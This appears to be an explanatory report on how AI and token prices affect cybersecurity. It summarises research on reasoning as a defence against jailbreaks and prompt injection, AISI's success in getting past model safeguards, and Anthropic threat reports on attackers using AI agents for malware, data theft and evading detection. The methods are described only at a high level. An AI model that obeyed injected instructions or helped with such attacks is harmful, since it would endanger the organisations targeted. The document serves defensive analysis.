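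The figures therefore support a clear advantage for defenders in software they control and can repair before release. For software already in use, the slow part appears to be writing, testing and installing patches, which cheaper tokens would speed up only if AI can do this work safely. The patches in DARPA's final took 45 minutes, but that didn't include installing them on systems in use, such as a hospital's computers.

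### Does more reasoning make a model harder to misuse?

Attacks on an AI model's safeguards are different, because the attacker tries to persuade the model to break its rules. Giving the model more time to reason could help it detect the attempt. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied how much computation the model used and, in several tests, how much effort the attacker put in.

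More reasoning made most of the attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. In one group of tests, the attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to a maths problem. In another, web pages contained instructions meant to mislead the model.

Extra reasoning helped less when the rule was unclear. A model can work out whether an answer to a sum is wrong, but more thought may not settle whether a borderline request breaks a vague policy. Zaremba and colleagues also found attacks that made the model reason too little or waste its effort, so a larger reasoning budget doesn't protect a model if the attacker can control how the model uses it.

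A follow-up paper, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), found that more reasoning could also make smaller open models more robust, but only if the reasoning was hidden from attackers. When attackers could see it, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because each additional step could reveal something harmful.

A company has to pay for the extra reasoning for all its customers. Adding 5,000 tokens to each of a million daily requests would cost $5,000 a day at $1 per million tokens, or about $385 after a 13-fold price cut. A separate filter may be a better use of the money, since Anthropic's now adds only about 1% to the computation. A company could also use both, reserving longer reasoning for requests the filter flags.

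Safeguards have become harder to defeat overall. AISI has found ways past those of every system it has tested, but on some newer models this took its experts hours instead of minutes. Hours of expert work can't be converted into a token cost. If an AI could do the same search, lower token prices might undo some of the progress, but no published figure shows what that search would cost against current safeguards.

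### What attackers do with AI

Records of banned accounts show what some attackers pay to do with AI. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Attackers used AI to write malware on two thirds of the accounts, and on 6.5% they used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

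This rise is consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous, but the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and could study in detail. Better detection of serious attackers could produce the same rise.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes the most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out the attack or directed other tools, while people chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen. In one theft from more than 40 companies' accounts, AI agents did nearly all the work in about 34 hours.

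In another case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to watch for signs that security products recognised its malware, and to change the malware until they no longer did. Defenders used to gain time with each new detection, because attackers had to rebuild their tools by hand. Anthropic says AI has shifted that burden back onto defenders, though it says only that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". Its report gives no cost figures for either side.

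Moody's analysts think high computing costs and restricted access currently limit attackers' use of frontier models in large campaigns. If so, a price cut would remove part of that protection. Open-weight models would remove more of it, and Moody's cites an AISI estimate that these are now four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, down from six to ten months.

Some attackers already avoid paying for inference. In one case in Anthropic's threat report, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks. A price cut doesn't help such attackers, because someone else pays for their tokens.
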